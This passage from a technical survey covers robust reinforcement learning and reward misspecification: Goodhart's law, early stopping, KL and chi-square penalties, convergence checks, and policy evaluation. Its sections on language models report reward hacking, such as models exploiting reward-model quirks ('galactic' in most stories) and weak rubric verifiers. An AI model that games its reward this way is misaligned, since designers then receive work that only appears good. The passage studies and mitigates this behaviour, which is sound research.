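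$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[r+\gamma\min_{b\in A(s',\pi)}\underline Q(s',b)\right]$$

For a fixed policy, repeated updates with this equation converge to the policy's worst-case values. The method needs no extra experience because it can compute $\underline Q$ from the transitions the agent has already collected.

The agent maximises its ordinary objective plus $\kappa$ times the estimated worst-case value. Another term penalises it for acting differently in similar states, with a larger penalty in states where a wrong action would reduce the return more. Liang and colleagues tried 40 values of $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. As $\kappa$ rose, the return under attack increased and the nominal return fell. With $\kappa$ close to zero, the agents behaved like ordinary ones, with high nominal returns and very low returns under attack.

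The WocaR results resemble the curve of best compromises that Xu and Mannor compute for small decision problems. But their calculation finds the best policy for each weight, whereas each WocaR point is the policy a neural network had when training stopped. The downward slope shows that the agents this algorithm produces face a trade-off, though better agents might not face the same one.

There are two reasons to think the measured curve differs from the true one. First, the estimate of $\underline Q$ can be too pessimistic. Computing $A(s,\pi)$ exactly is difficult for a neural network, so the method can use a larger set that includes actions no attacker could induce. A higher $\kappa$ then makes the agent give up nominal return to avoid impossible attacks. Second, the ordinary end of the curve was not optimal on every robot. In the same paper's comparison, an ordinary Walker2d agent had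 a nominal return of 4,472 and a worst measured return of 804, while an agent trained with another robust method had 5,251 and 1,395. The second agent trained for more steps, which may explain part of its advantage.

Results on Walker2d also provide some evidence for an inherent trade-off. The WocaR agent learned to lower its body while walking, which plausibly makes it harder to knock off balance. Its nominal return was 4,156, 7% less than the ordinary agent's. If a low stance is slower than an upright one, some of this loss would remain however long the agent trained. The experiment does not test this because it does not compare the fastest possible walk in each stance.

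Returns from different implementations of the same method can differ by more than the trade-off being studied. Liang and colleagues report a nominal return of 5,596 and a worst measured return of 3,164 for WocaR on Ant. When Li and colleagues trained WocaR agents with the official code, their median agent reached only 4,069 and 1,830. BARPO's figures fall between the two sets on both measures. In the original comparison, the ordinary Ant agent had a nominal return of 5,687, so robust training lowered it by just 91, or 1.6%, while raising the worst measured return by more than 5,700. In the later comparison, WocaR appears to reduce the nominal return by 24%. Any reduction inherent to robustness would be the same in both studies if the task and the permitted disturbances were the same, so most of the 24% probably reflects how the agents trained.

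## Errors in the reward function

Better training closed much of the gap between ordinary and robust agents on the simulated robots, but it can widen the gap when the reward itself is wrong. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want an agent to achieve, so the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates the intended one. Nominal return is then the return under the proxy, and true return is the return under the intended reward. We can treat the intended reward as one member of an uncertainty set of rewards around the proxy.

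A policy can have a high proxy return because it is good or because the proxy overestimates its true return. The harder training optimises the proxy return, the more it favours overestimated policies. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the true return starts to fall while the proxy return still rises, researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

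### Choosing the highest score

Suppose each candidate policy has a true value and an error, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The designer sees only their sum, the proxy score, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Proxy score of the chosen policy | Its true value | Highest true value among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
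| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

On average, half of the winning score is error, because the values and errors have equal variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the share of the score that reflects true value is the variance of the values divided by the total variance. If the errors were half as large, that share would rise to 80%.

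In this case, true value still rises with more candidates. But between 10 and 1,000 candidates, the overstatement doubles and the shortfall from the best available candidate grows from 0.45 to 0.95.

The result changes if very large errors are more common. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, half of them lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 exceeds 100. The chosen policy's true value is then about 0.4 with 10 candidates, 0.06 with 100 and 0.006 with 1,000. In a large group, some candidate almost always has an enormous error and is chosen regardless of its true value.

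*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about policies whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, assuming that errors in the reward are independent of true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of these policies falls back to the average of all policies as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors is thin enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of these policies grows without bound instead.

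The effect of errors also depends on whether they are independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur with low true values. Selecting for a high score then drives the true value towards zero, the lowest possible in that example.

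Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate is still selected.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

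$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The return of a policy $\pi$ is linear in its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, because it is the sum of $\eta^\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function gives a direction in this solid, and the angle $\theta$ between two directions measures how far apart the reward functions are in direction.

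Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face, it must turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

For example, an agent might make two decisions per episode, taking a bonus option with probability $x$ in the first and $y$ in the second. The proxy return is $x+0.2y$, but the second option is harmful, so the true return is $x-0.2y$. The angle between the two rewards is 22.6 degrees.

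| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Path reaches the edge | 1 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Convergence | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Until $x$ reaches 1, most of the proxy's improvement comes from the first decision, where the proxy and true rewards are equal. After that, only $y$ can still increase, and any increase in the proxy return reduces the true return by the same amount.

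### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues turn this picture into a stopping rule. Let $J_1$ be the proxy return and $R_1$ the proxy reward, without the components that no policy can influence. Training stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ whose next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance. If it is above the threshold, the next step does not lower the return under any reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy, but if it is below, the step lowers the return under at least one of them. In the example, with distance measured in the plane of $x$ and $y$, the gain per unit is 1.02 at first and 0.2 along the edge. The threshold is 0.39, so training stops as soon as it reaches the edge.

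Early stopping is therefore a form of robust training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, then of all the policies on the path, the rule picks the one with the highest worst-case return over all rewards of a given size within angle $\theta$ of the proxy. In the example, no policy off the path has a higher worst-case return either, if we measure returns relative to the starting policy. If the proxy was right after all, stopping early reduces the return by $1.20-1.12=0.08$.

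The guarantee depends on the designer's bound on $\theta$. If the true angle exceeds this bound, the true return can fall as far as it would without the rule. If the bound is too loose, or the gain per unit of distance does not fall steadily, training may stop too soon, but the true return still does not drop. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large tasks.

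The researchers tested the stopping rule on grid worlds, random decision processes and decision trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment and rewards. They computed the policies by value iteration, so neither scarce data nor neural networks could explain a fall in true return. Without the rule, the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It therefore suits tasks where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

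### Measurements on language models

Much of the evidence on proxy rewards comes from language models. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in a setting where they knew the true reward. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

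$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance. Without a distance penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the fit holds that far, training about 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point removes the entire gain.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

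More recent models still show the pattern. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). The reward-model score kept rising, but the model's score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 on an external counselling benchmark and from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic". When a second language model looked for such habits during training and added penalties for them, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5. The reward-model scores were lower than without penalties, so the agent achieved higher true quality with a lower proxy return.

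Another kind of proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria checked by a language model, the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong verifier. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger models reviewed the criteria for which the agent had newly earned credit. With the weak verifier, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

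On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the agent with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The agent with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. But the rubric also had errors. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged medical answers by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and very little penalised mistakes. Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

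Overoptimisation does not always occur within a normal training run. *CodeScaler* (2026) used a reward model's scores to train a model to write programs. Both the scores and the proportion of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose steadily through 650 steps. Stopping at step 250, the run's original length, would have lost the later gains.

A designer can decide when to stop training by tracking an independent measure of quality, but that may be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's peak score. With the weak verifier, the training reward was still near its highest value at the end of the run, so it did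 not help in deciding when to stop.

Collecting new feedback during training can correct the proxy reward, but the correction may not last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained only on numerical scores became overoptimised within 200 steps after every update. A reward model that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more resistant to overoptimisation.

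### Penalising distance from a reference policy

A second remedy is to keep the agent close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The agent maximises its expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response $y$ with proxy reward $\hat r(y)$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

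Gao and colleagues found that, in their runs, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, but they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The penalty limits how much the agent can improve even when the proxy is right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. At $K=2$ the gain is at most two standard deviations, and doubling that limit requires quadrupling $K$.

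The best budget depends on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. With $M$ comparisons, of which a proportion $p$ is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once the budget $K$ exceeds $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, increasing it further cannot raise the limit on achievable gain and increases the risk of overoptimisation. Doubling the data raises the useful budget by only about 0.7. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted square root of $\log M$. These experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so they did not test reinforcement learning itself.

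A distance penalty also limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but not in which direction. In a task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier checks only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer, so a wrong answer with the correct last two digits earns the same full reward as a correct answer. The ratio of correct answers to these wrong ones therefore stays the same as in the reference policy, by the formula for $\pi(y)$.

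Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that a new policy raises this probability to $10/t$. The average proxy reward then rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is about 0.01 at $t=10{,}000$ and about 0.00015 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. At the larger value of $t$, the agent behaves differently in only one case in 100,000, so its true return need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed reward. However, the two reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, and the highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

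*Better Call Reward* (2026) suggests that real models can also get worse while their measured KL divergence is small. In a legal-reasoning experiment, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The sample is small, and if the log averages over tokens, the divergence for a whole answer was much larger.

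In the example with probabilities $1/t^2$ and $10/t$, the chi-square divergence stays at about 100 for every large $t$, so a chi-square penalty would still discourage the change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies this divergence to occupancy measures and proves that optimising a proxy with a suitable penalty improves the true return if the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. In its experiments, the chi-square penalty often led to a higher true return than a KL penalty.

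A KL penalty matters less if the proxy reward is accurate. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and removing the penalty changed the model's accuracy only slightly.

### Optimising the worst reward in a set

The designer can also specify a set of plausible rewards and train for the worst of them, as robust planning does for transition probabilities. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) show that training with a distance penalty or an entropy bonus already does this implicitly, because the resulting policy maximises the worst-case return over a particular set of rewards. Choosing the set directly lets the designer protect against the errors that seem most likely.

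For all rewards of equal size within angle $\theta$ of the proxy, Karwowski and colleagues reduce the problem to maximising

$$J_1(\pi)-\tan(\theta)\,\|R_1\|\,\|\eta^\pi_\perp\|$$

where $\eta^\pi_\perp$ is the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy reward. The agent pays a penalty for behaviour that the proxy does not reward, since another plausible reward might count it as harmful. Unlike early stopping, this method searches all policies instead of only those on the training path. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops practical algorithms for a related set of rewards and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods in several environments.

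In the two-option example, this approach can lose reward if the proxy was right. If the designer suspects that the risky option's reward of 10 overstates the true benefit by up to 2, the option's worst-case value is $0.9\times8=7.2$, so the robust-optimal policy takes the safe option worth 8. If the 10 was correct, the agent loses 1 at every decision, however long it trains. If the designer can narrow the possible error to 1, the worst-case value rises to 8.1, so the agent takes the risky option and robustness no longer reduces its reward.

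## Checking whether training has converged

For a small decision problem, we can compute the optimal and the robust-optimal policy exactly. Experiments with neural networks instead compare the policies that two agents happen to have when the training budget runs out, and one agent may be much closer to its own optimum than the other. Let $e$ be the nominal return that the ordinary agent still lacks compared with the optimal policy, and $f$ the nominal return that the robust agent still lacks compared with the robust-optimal policy. Then

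$$\text{measured gap in nominal return}=\text{price of robustness}-e+f$$

Suppose the true gap is 5. If $e=2$ and $f=30$, the measured gap is 33, and most of it would disappear with enough training. If $e=30$ and $f=2$, the measured gap is −23, and robustness seems to improve the nominal return. Unfinished training distorts the measured loss from fragility in the same way.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) describes a typical protocol. The researchers trained agents on CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 per step for at most 500 steps. Each agent trained for 500 episodes, with three random seeds. The exploration rate fell to 5% by episode 200 and stayed there. They then tested the final policies for 20 episodes in each of several changed environments. For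 their robust method, they tried six sizes of the uncertainty set and three values of another setting, and reported the best. When they weakened the push by 60% or more, the robust agent earned roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much reward as an ordinary deep Q-network.

These results come from agents trained for 500 episodes, or at most 250,000 updates. They don't show whether the ordinary agent would perform as well as the robust agent after 5,000 episodes or whether the gap would widen. Picking the best of up to 18 combinations also favours the robust method unless the ordinary agents get as much tuning.

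### Comparing with the exact solution

The strongest check is to run both training algorithms on a problem small enough to solve exactly with ordinary and robust value iteration. Those solutions give $e$, $f$ and both true gaps directly.

Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, used cliff walking this way to compare two methods of ordinary training, Q-learning and residual gradient learning. Residual gradient learning adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent on the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Both methods stored $Q$ in a table, and Wang and Ueda tracked its distance from the exact $Q^*$. Residual gradient learning was much slower. By their analysis, doubling the width of the grid should multiply the learning time by about four for Q-learning and eight for residual gradient learning, and the experiments roughly agreed.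 If the two methods were compared after any fixed amount of training, they would therefore appear to differ in quality, although they actually differed in speed.

Failure on a small grid is strong evidence against an algorithm, but success there is only weak evidence that the same algorithm will work with a neural network on a robot. A comparison with an exact solution also requires that the solution be for the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues compared their network with a table-based algorithm that they describe as solving the robust equations exactly, yet the network's return was often more than twice as high. One possible reason is that CartPole has four continuous state variables, so a table has to group many states together, and its solution is exact only for that coarser problem. Another is that a robust-optimal policy maximizes only the worst-case return, so a different policy can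 beat it in any particular changed environment. We therefore can't use the comparison to judge how close the network came to its optimum.

### Bounding the error with the Bellman residual

In larger problems, $Q^*$ is unknown, but we can still measure the Bellman residual (or Bellman error) of a learned $Q$. If the largest residual is $\delta$, then $Q$ is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$ everywhere, by the bound behind CAR-DQN. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound allows $Q$ to differ from $Q^*$ by up to 5.

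It is also possible to bound the loss in return. Let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes the action with the largest $Q$. For this policy, the Bellman update for $\pi$ and the optimality update give the same result on $Q$, so $Q$ is also within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values $Q^\pi$. The return of $\pi$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

below the optimum, which is 10 in this case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is a tenth of the largest possible return. Many of the trade-offs that researchers report are smaller than this. To guarantee a loss below 1, the residual would have to be below 0.005 in every state.

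The bound on $Q$ cannot be improved in general. If $Q$ is 5 too high everywhere, the left side of the Bellman equation is too high by 5 and the right side by $0.99\times5=4.95$, so the residual is 0.05. If the errors instead alternate between +5 and −5 from one step to the next, the residual is 9.95. Two value functions equally far from $Q^*$ can thus have residuals that differ by a factor of 199, or about 40,000 after squaring. In this example, the error with the smaller residual is harmless, since adding 5 to every value leaves the preferred actions unchanged.

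Training software usually reports an average squared residual over sampled transitions, which is even weaker evidence. In the cliff-walking experiment, residual gradient learning was further from $Q^*$ than Q-learning was at the same average squared residual. Randomness in the environment also inflates this average. In the example with the safe and the risky option, the exact value of the risky one is 9, but a single trial gives a residual of 1 or −9, so the average square is 9 even though $Q$ is perfect. Measuring the true residual requires averaging over many outcomes of the same action in the same state before squaring.

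The same bounds hold for robust training on rectangular uncertainty sets, with the robust Bellman equation in place of the ordinary one. The residual then includes a minimum over the adversary's choices, so it is unreliable if the search for that minimum misses the most harmful choice.

A large residual is easier to interpret. Wang and Ueda show that a deep Q-network can diverge in realistic settings, which would show up as a growing residual. They also propose a variant that provably converges, meaning that its loss never rises. This guarantee rules out divergence but does not limit how far the learned values can be from $Q^*$.

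For policy gradient methods, the corresponding check is whether the gradient is close to zero, which at best indicates a stationary point. This check can fail because, for some problems, the return is such a jagged function of the policy that no gradient exists, as Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*.

### Training for longer

A more practical check is to train both agents several times longer and see whether the gaps change. If the gaps shrink, part of the original trade-off came from too little training. If they stay the same, the agents may have converged, or both may be stuck or improving too slowly to notice.

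We can roughly extrapolate from the gaps at two training budgets. Suppose the temporary part of the gap shrinks as one over the square root of training time. If quadrupling the budget reduces the gap from 300 to 200, the temporary part must have halved from 200 to 100, which leaves a permanent gap of 100. Neural networks need not follow this rate, so a third, longer run is a useful test of the estimate.

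In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, the permitted disturbance grew during the first three quarters of training. A longer run could stretch this schedule or keep it and add more steps at the full disturbance. Adding steps tests whether the original agents had converged, while stretching the schedule also changes how the agents are trained before the disturbance reaches its full size. If the step size has already fallen to zero, it has to be raised again for the extra steps to have any effect.

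More training can also destroy a good policy. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by imitating the best three of five attempts. Its success rate peaked near 0.4, then collapsed to zero. When fewer than three attempts succeeded, the agent also imitated failures, which made success rarer and the next update worse. If training had stopped at the peak, the experiment would not have revealed the collapse. An experimenter who extends a run should therefore keep the earlier policies and report the best one alongside the last.

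### Starting from other policies

Longer training does not help an agent that is stuck at a poor stationary point, but a different starting policy might. Exact gradients do not prevent an agent from getting stuck. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) used them for policy optimisation on a small grid and still found poor results, which it traced to the shape of the objective.

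The results of a convergence check depend on the number of restarts. In the two-state problem of Li and colleagues, robust training gets stuck at a low return from about a third of starting policies. With three random starts, there is a 30% chance that no run gets stuck. There is also a 26% chance that at least two do, in which case the median run is a stuck one. With 17 starts, the chance that no run gets stuck is 0.1%.

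Runs can also reach different results for reasons other than their starting policy. *RLVP* (2026) reports two theorem-proving runs with the same learning rate and otherwise identical setups. Averaging them would misrepresent both, because one reached full success, while in the other the gradient exploded to more than a billion and success fell to zero and never recovered.

Agreement between restarts is still weak evidence that a policy is optimal, because training may reach the best policy from only a few starting points. If 5% of starts lead to it, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

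We can also start robust training from the ordinarily trained policy, and ordinary training from the robust one. Each is a useful source of good starting policies that random starts don't use. In the two-state problem, this reveals the trap immediately, because robust training stays at the optimal policy if it starts from the result of ordinary training.

In general, there are two results to look for:

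- If robust training reaches a higher worst-case return from the ordinary policy than from scratch, the original robust agent was not robust-optimal.
- If ordinary training reaches a higher nominal return from the robust policy than from scratch, the original ordinary agent was not optimal.

Either result could be due to the extra training alone, so the agents that start from scratch should get the same total number of steps. The exchange may also miss a better policy. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) moved in a straight line between the network parameters of policies with similar returns. They found large valleys of low return between policies from different runs, but typically none between policies from the same run. An agent that starts from a trained policy may therefore stay in that policy's region, so the exchange is worth repeating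 with policies from several runs.

### When the robust agent has the higher nominal return

If a robustly trained agent has a higher nominal return than an ordinary agent, the ordinary agent was not optimal. This dominance test needs no knowledge of $Q^*$ and no assumption about the training algorithm. But it cannot show that an ordinary agent is optimal, because an ordinary agent that has a higher nominal return than the robust one may still be far from optimal.

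On the Hopper robot, Li and colleagues report a nominal return of 3,684 for their best robust method, BARPO, and 3,081 for ordinary PPO, with standard deviations of 20 and 638 over 50 episodes. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of 50 gives the standard error of each average. Combining these gives a standard error of 90 for the difference of 603, so luck in the test episodes cannot plausibly explain the difference.

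The study includes three other robust methods: Zhang and colleagues' penalty, WocaR, and RADIAL, which trains with provable bounds on the effect of false observations.

| Robust method on Hopper | Nominal return | Lead over ordinary PPO | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 3,518 | 437 | 98 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 | 173 | 135 |
| WocaR | 3,629 | 548 | 90 |
| BARPO | 3,684 | 603 | 90 |

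Only RADIAL's lead is small enough to be luck. The ordinary agent in this comparison was clearly not optimal.

Whether BARPO's lead of 603 means that PPO usually falls short on Hopper depends on how much returns vary between training runs. The standard deviations above measure only the variation between episodes of one agent, the median of 17. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about $0.43s$, so a lead of 603 is more than two standard errors only if $s$ is below about 700. $s$ could be larger than that, so some of the other 16 ordinary agents may have matched BARPO. An estimate of the price of robustness should use the best ordinary agent available, because the price is defined relative to the best policy that exists.

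Scores under attack can strengthen the test, because the return of an agent that acts on false observations is also a lower bound on the optimum. On Walker2d, the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty earned 5,029 under one attack. Without an attack, ordinary PPO earned 4,662 and BARPO earned 4,732, so both were at least roughly 300 below the optimum. On HalfCheetah and Ant, no robust agent in the study beat the ordinary one, so the test is inconclusive.

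CartPole offers an even simpler test because the highest possible return is 500. Ghosh and colleagues tested pole lengths from 25% to 200% of the original, including the original length. The robust agent stayed near 500 throughout, while the best ordinary agent ranged from about 330 to 480. An agent whose expected return is 500 must score 500 in practically every episode, so chance cannot explain a score of 480. The ordinary agents therefore had not converged to an optimal policy even for their training environment.

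Conversely, if the ordinary agent has the higher worst-case return, the robust agent was not robust-optimal. This is harder to establish because it requires a proven lower limit on the ordinary agent's worst-case return. An attack gives only an upper limit, since it may miss the most harmful disturbance.

### Policies that keep changing

An agent whose learning curve has flattened may still be changing its behaviour. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that, in a typical run on Atari games, one update of a deep Q-network changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

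Late in training, when performance no longer changed, each update still altered the preferred action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal, so most of these changes did not improve the policy. The changes continued when the researchers fixed the training data or replaced the moving targets with observed returns, but became much rarer when a linear function replaced the deep network. An algorithm that widens the difference in value between actions also reduced them, which suggests that many of the changes occur where two actions have similar learned values.

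A deep network shares its parameters across states, so an update on one batch also changes its outputs for states outside that batch. According to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), these unintended changes in the values and the policy cause further changes in each other. Two neighbouring checkpoints may therefore have the same nominal return but different worst-case returns.

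In continuous control, a single update can also change the return itself. Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies from three algorithms and separately applied 1,000 different updates to each policy, using a different batch of data for each update. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates led to unexpectedly poor returns. The failing robots usually moved just like the successful ones until a sudden misstep. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often updates led to these poor returns. One Hopper policy had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to falling, while another hopped upright and was very stable. The researchers also found parameters with a similar return and much less variation, so at least some of this instability could be avoided without lowering the return.

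Long training does not remove the effect. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) trained PPO for 60 million steps with ten seeds per task, then measured the standard deviation of the return after one more update. It also tested a version of PPO that penalises extreme values in the predicted distribution of returns.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
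| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the variation by 75% on Walker2D at a similar return, but increased it on HalfCheetah.

Robustness to parameter changes also depends on the training algorithm. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random changes to a network's parameters can be before half of the altered copies fail the task. On small control and grid tasks, networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO, depending on the measure. This is plausible because evolution strategies train on randomly altered copies of the network, so they favour parameters that still perform well when slightly changed.

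Variation of this size can hide a trade-off or make one appear where none exists. On HalfCheetah without attacks, BARPO's return was 211 lower than ordinary PPO's. If the return varies from update to update with a standard deviation of 265, the difference between two single checkpoints has a standard error of 375. Averaging 20 well-separated checkpoints for each method would reduce it to 84, making a gap of 211 detectable. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two studies used different simulators. Averaging checkpoints also accounts only for variation within a run, so the comparison still needs several runs of each method.

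## Measuring the return and robustness of a finished policy

A policy that changes with every update has no single return to measure, so the experimenter has to freeze it before testing. Freezing means fixing the network's parameters and everything else that affects the agent's actions, such as the amount of search a game program does before each move. The experimenter can then measure the nominal return by careful averaging. The worst-case return is harder to measure because the experimenter must find the most harmful disturbance, and the search for it can fail.

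### Nominal return

The experimenter first switches off exploration noise, as Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024) did in *Beyond Expected Return* for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains with an entropy bonus and normally draws its actions at random. But the experimenter should keep any randomness that the policy needs. In the three-state example with false observations, an agent that starts in state 1 does best by staying about 90% of the time. If a tester made it always take its likelier action, its worst-case return would fall from 60.7 to 0.

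Measured returns vary between episodes and also between training runs. Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ agents and tests each for $m$ episodes. If $s_b$ is the standard deviation between runs and $s_w$ the standard deviation between episodes of one agent, the average has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{n}+\frac{s_w^2}{nm}}$$

If returns have a standard deviation of $s_b=400$ between agents and $s_w=600$ between episodes of the same agent, testing five agents for 20 episodes each gives a standard error of 189 for the mean return. Testing each agent for 1,000 episodes reduces it only to 179, but spreading the original 100 episodes over 20 agents reduces it to 108. A comparison of training methods therefore benefits more from extra agents than from extra episodes. For a decision about one particular policy, such as whether to put it on a robot, only the variation between its own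 episodes matters.

Flageat and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm and tested each for 256 episodes. They averaged the results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, and computed bootstrap intervals by repeatedly redrawing the runs at random and recomputing that mean. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers than an ordinary mean, but it can hide the failures of a training method that collapses in one run out of five, so a report should also include the individual results.

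### How much the return varies

Two policies with the same average return can differ in how reliably they achieve it. Flageat and colleagues call this reliability "policy reproducibility" and propose a score that takes it into account, the lower confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi)=\bar R-\alpha\,\mathrm{MAD},\qquad\mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\left|R_i-\operatorname{median}(R)\right|$$

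Here $\bar R$ is the average return over the test episodes, $R_i$ is the return in episode $i$, and the weight $\alpha$ represents how much the user dislikes variation. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the distance from the median within which half of the returns lie. At $\alpha=0$ the score equals $\bar R$. Despite its name, the score does not measure uncertainty about the average, because the MAD does not shrink as the number of test episodes grows.

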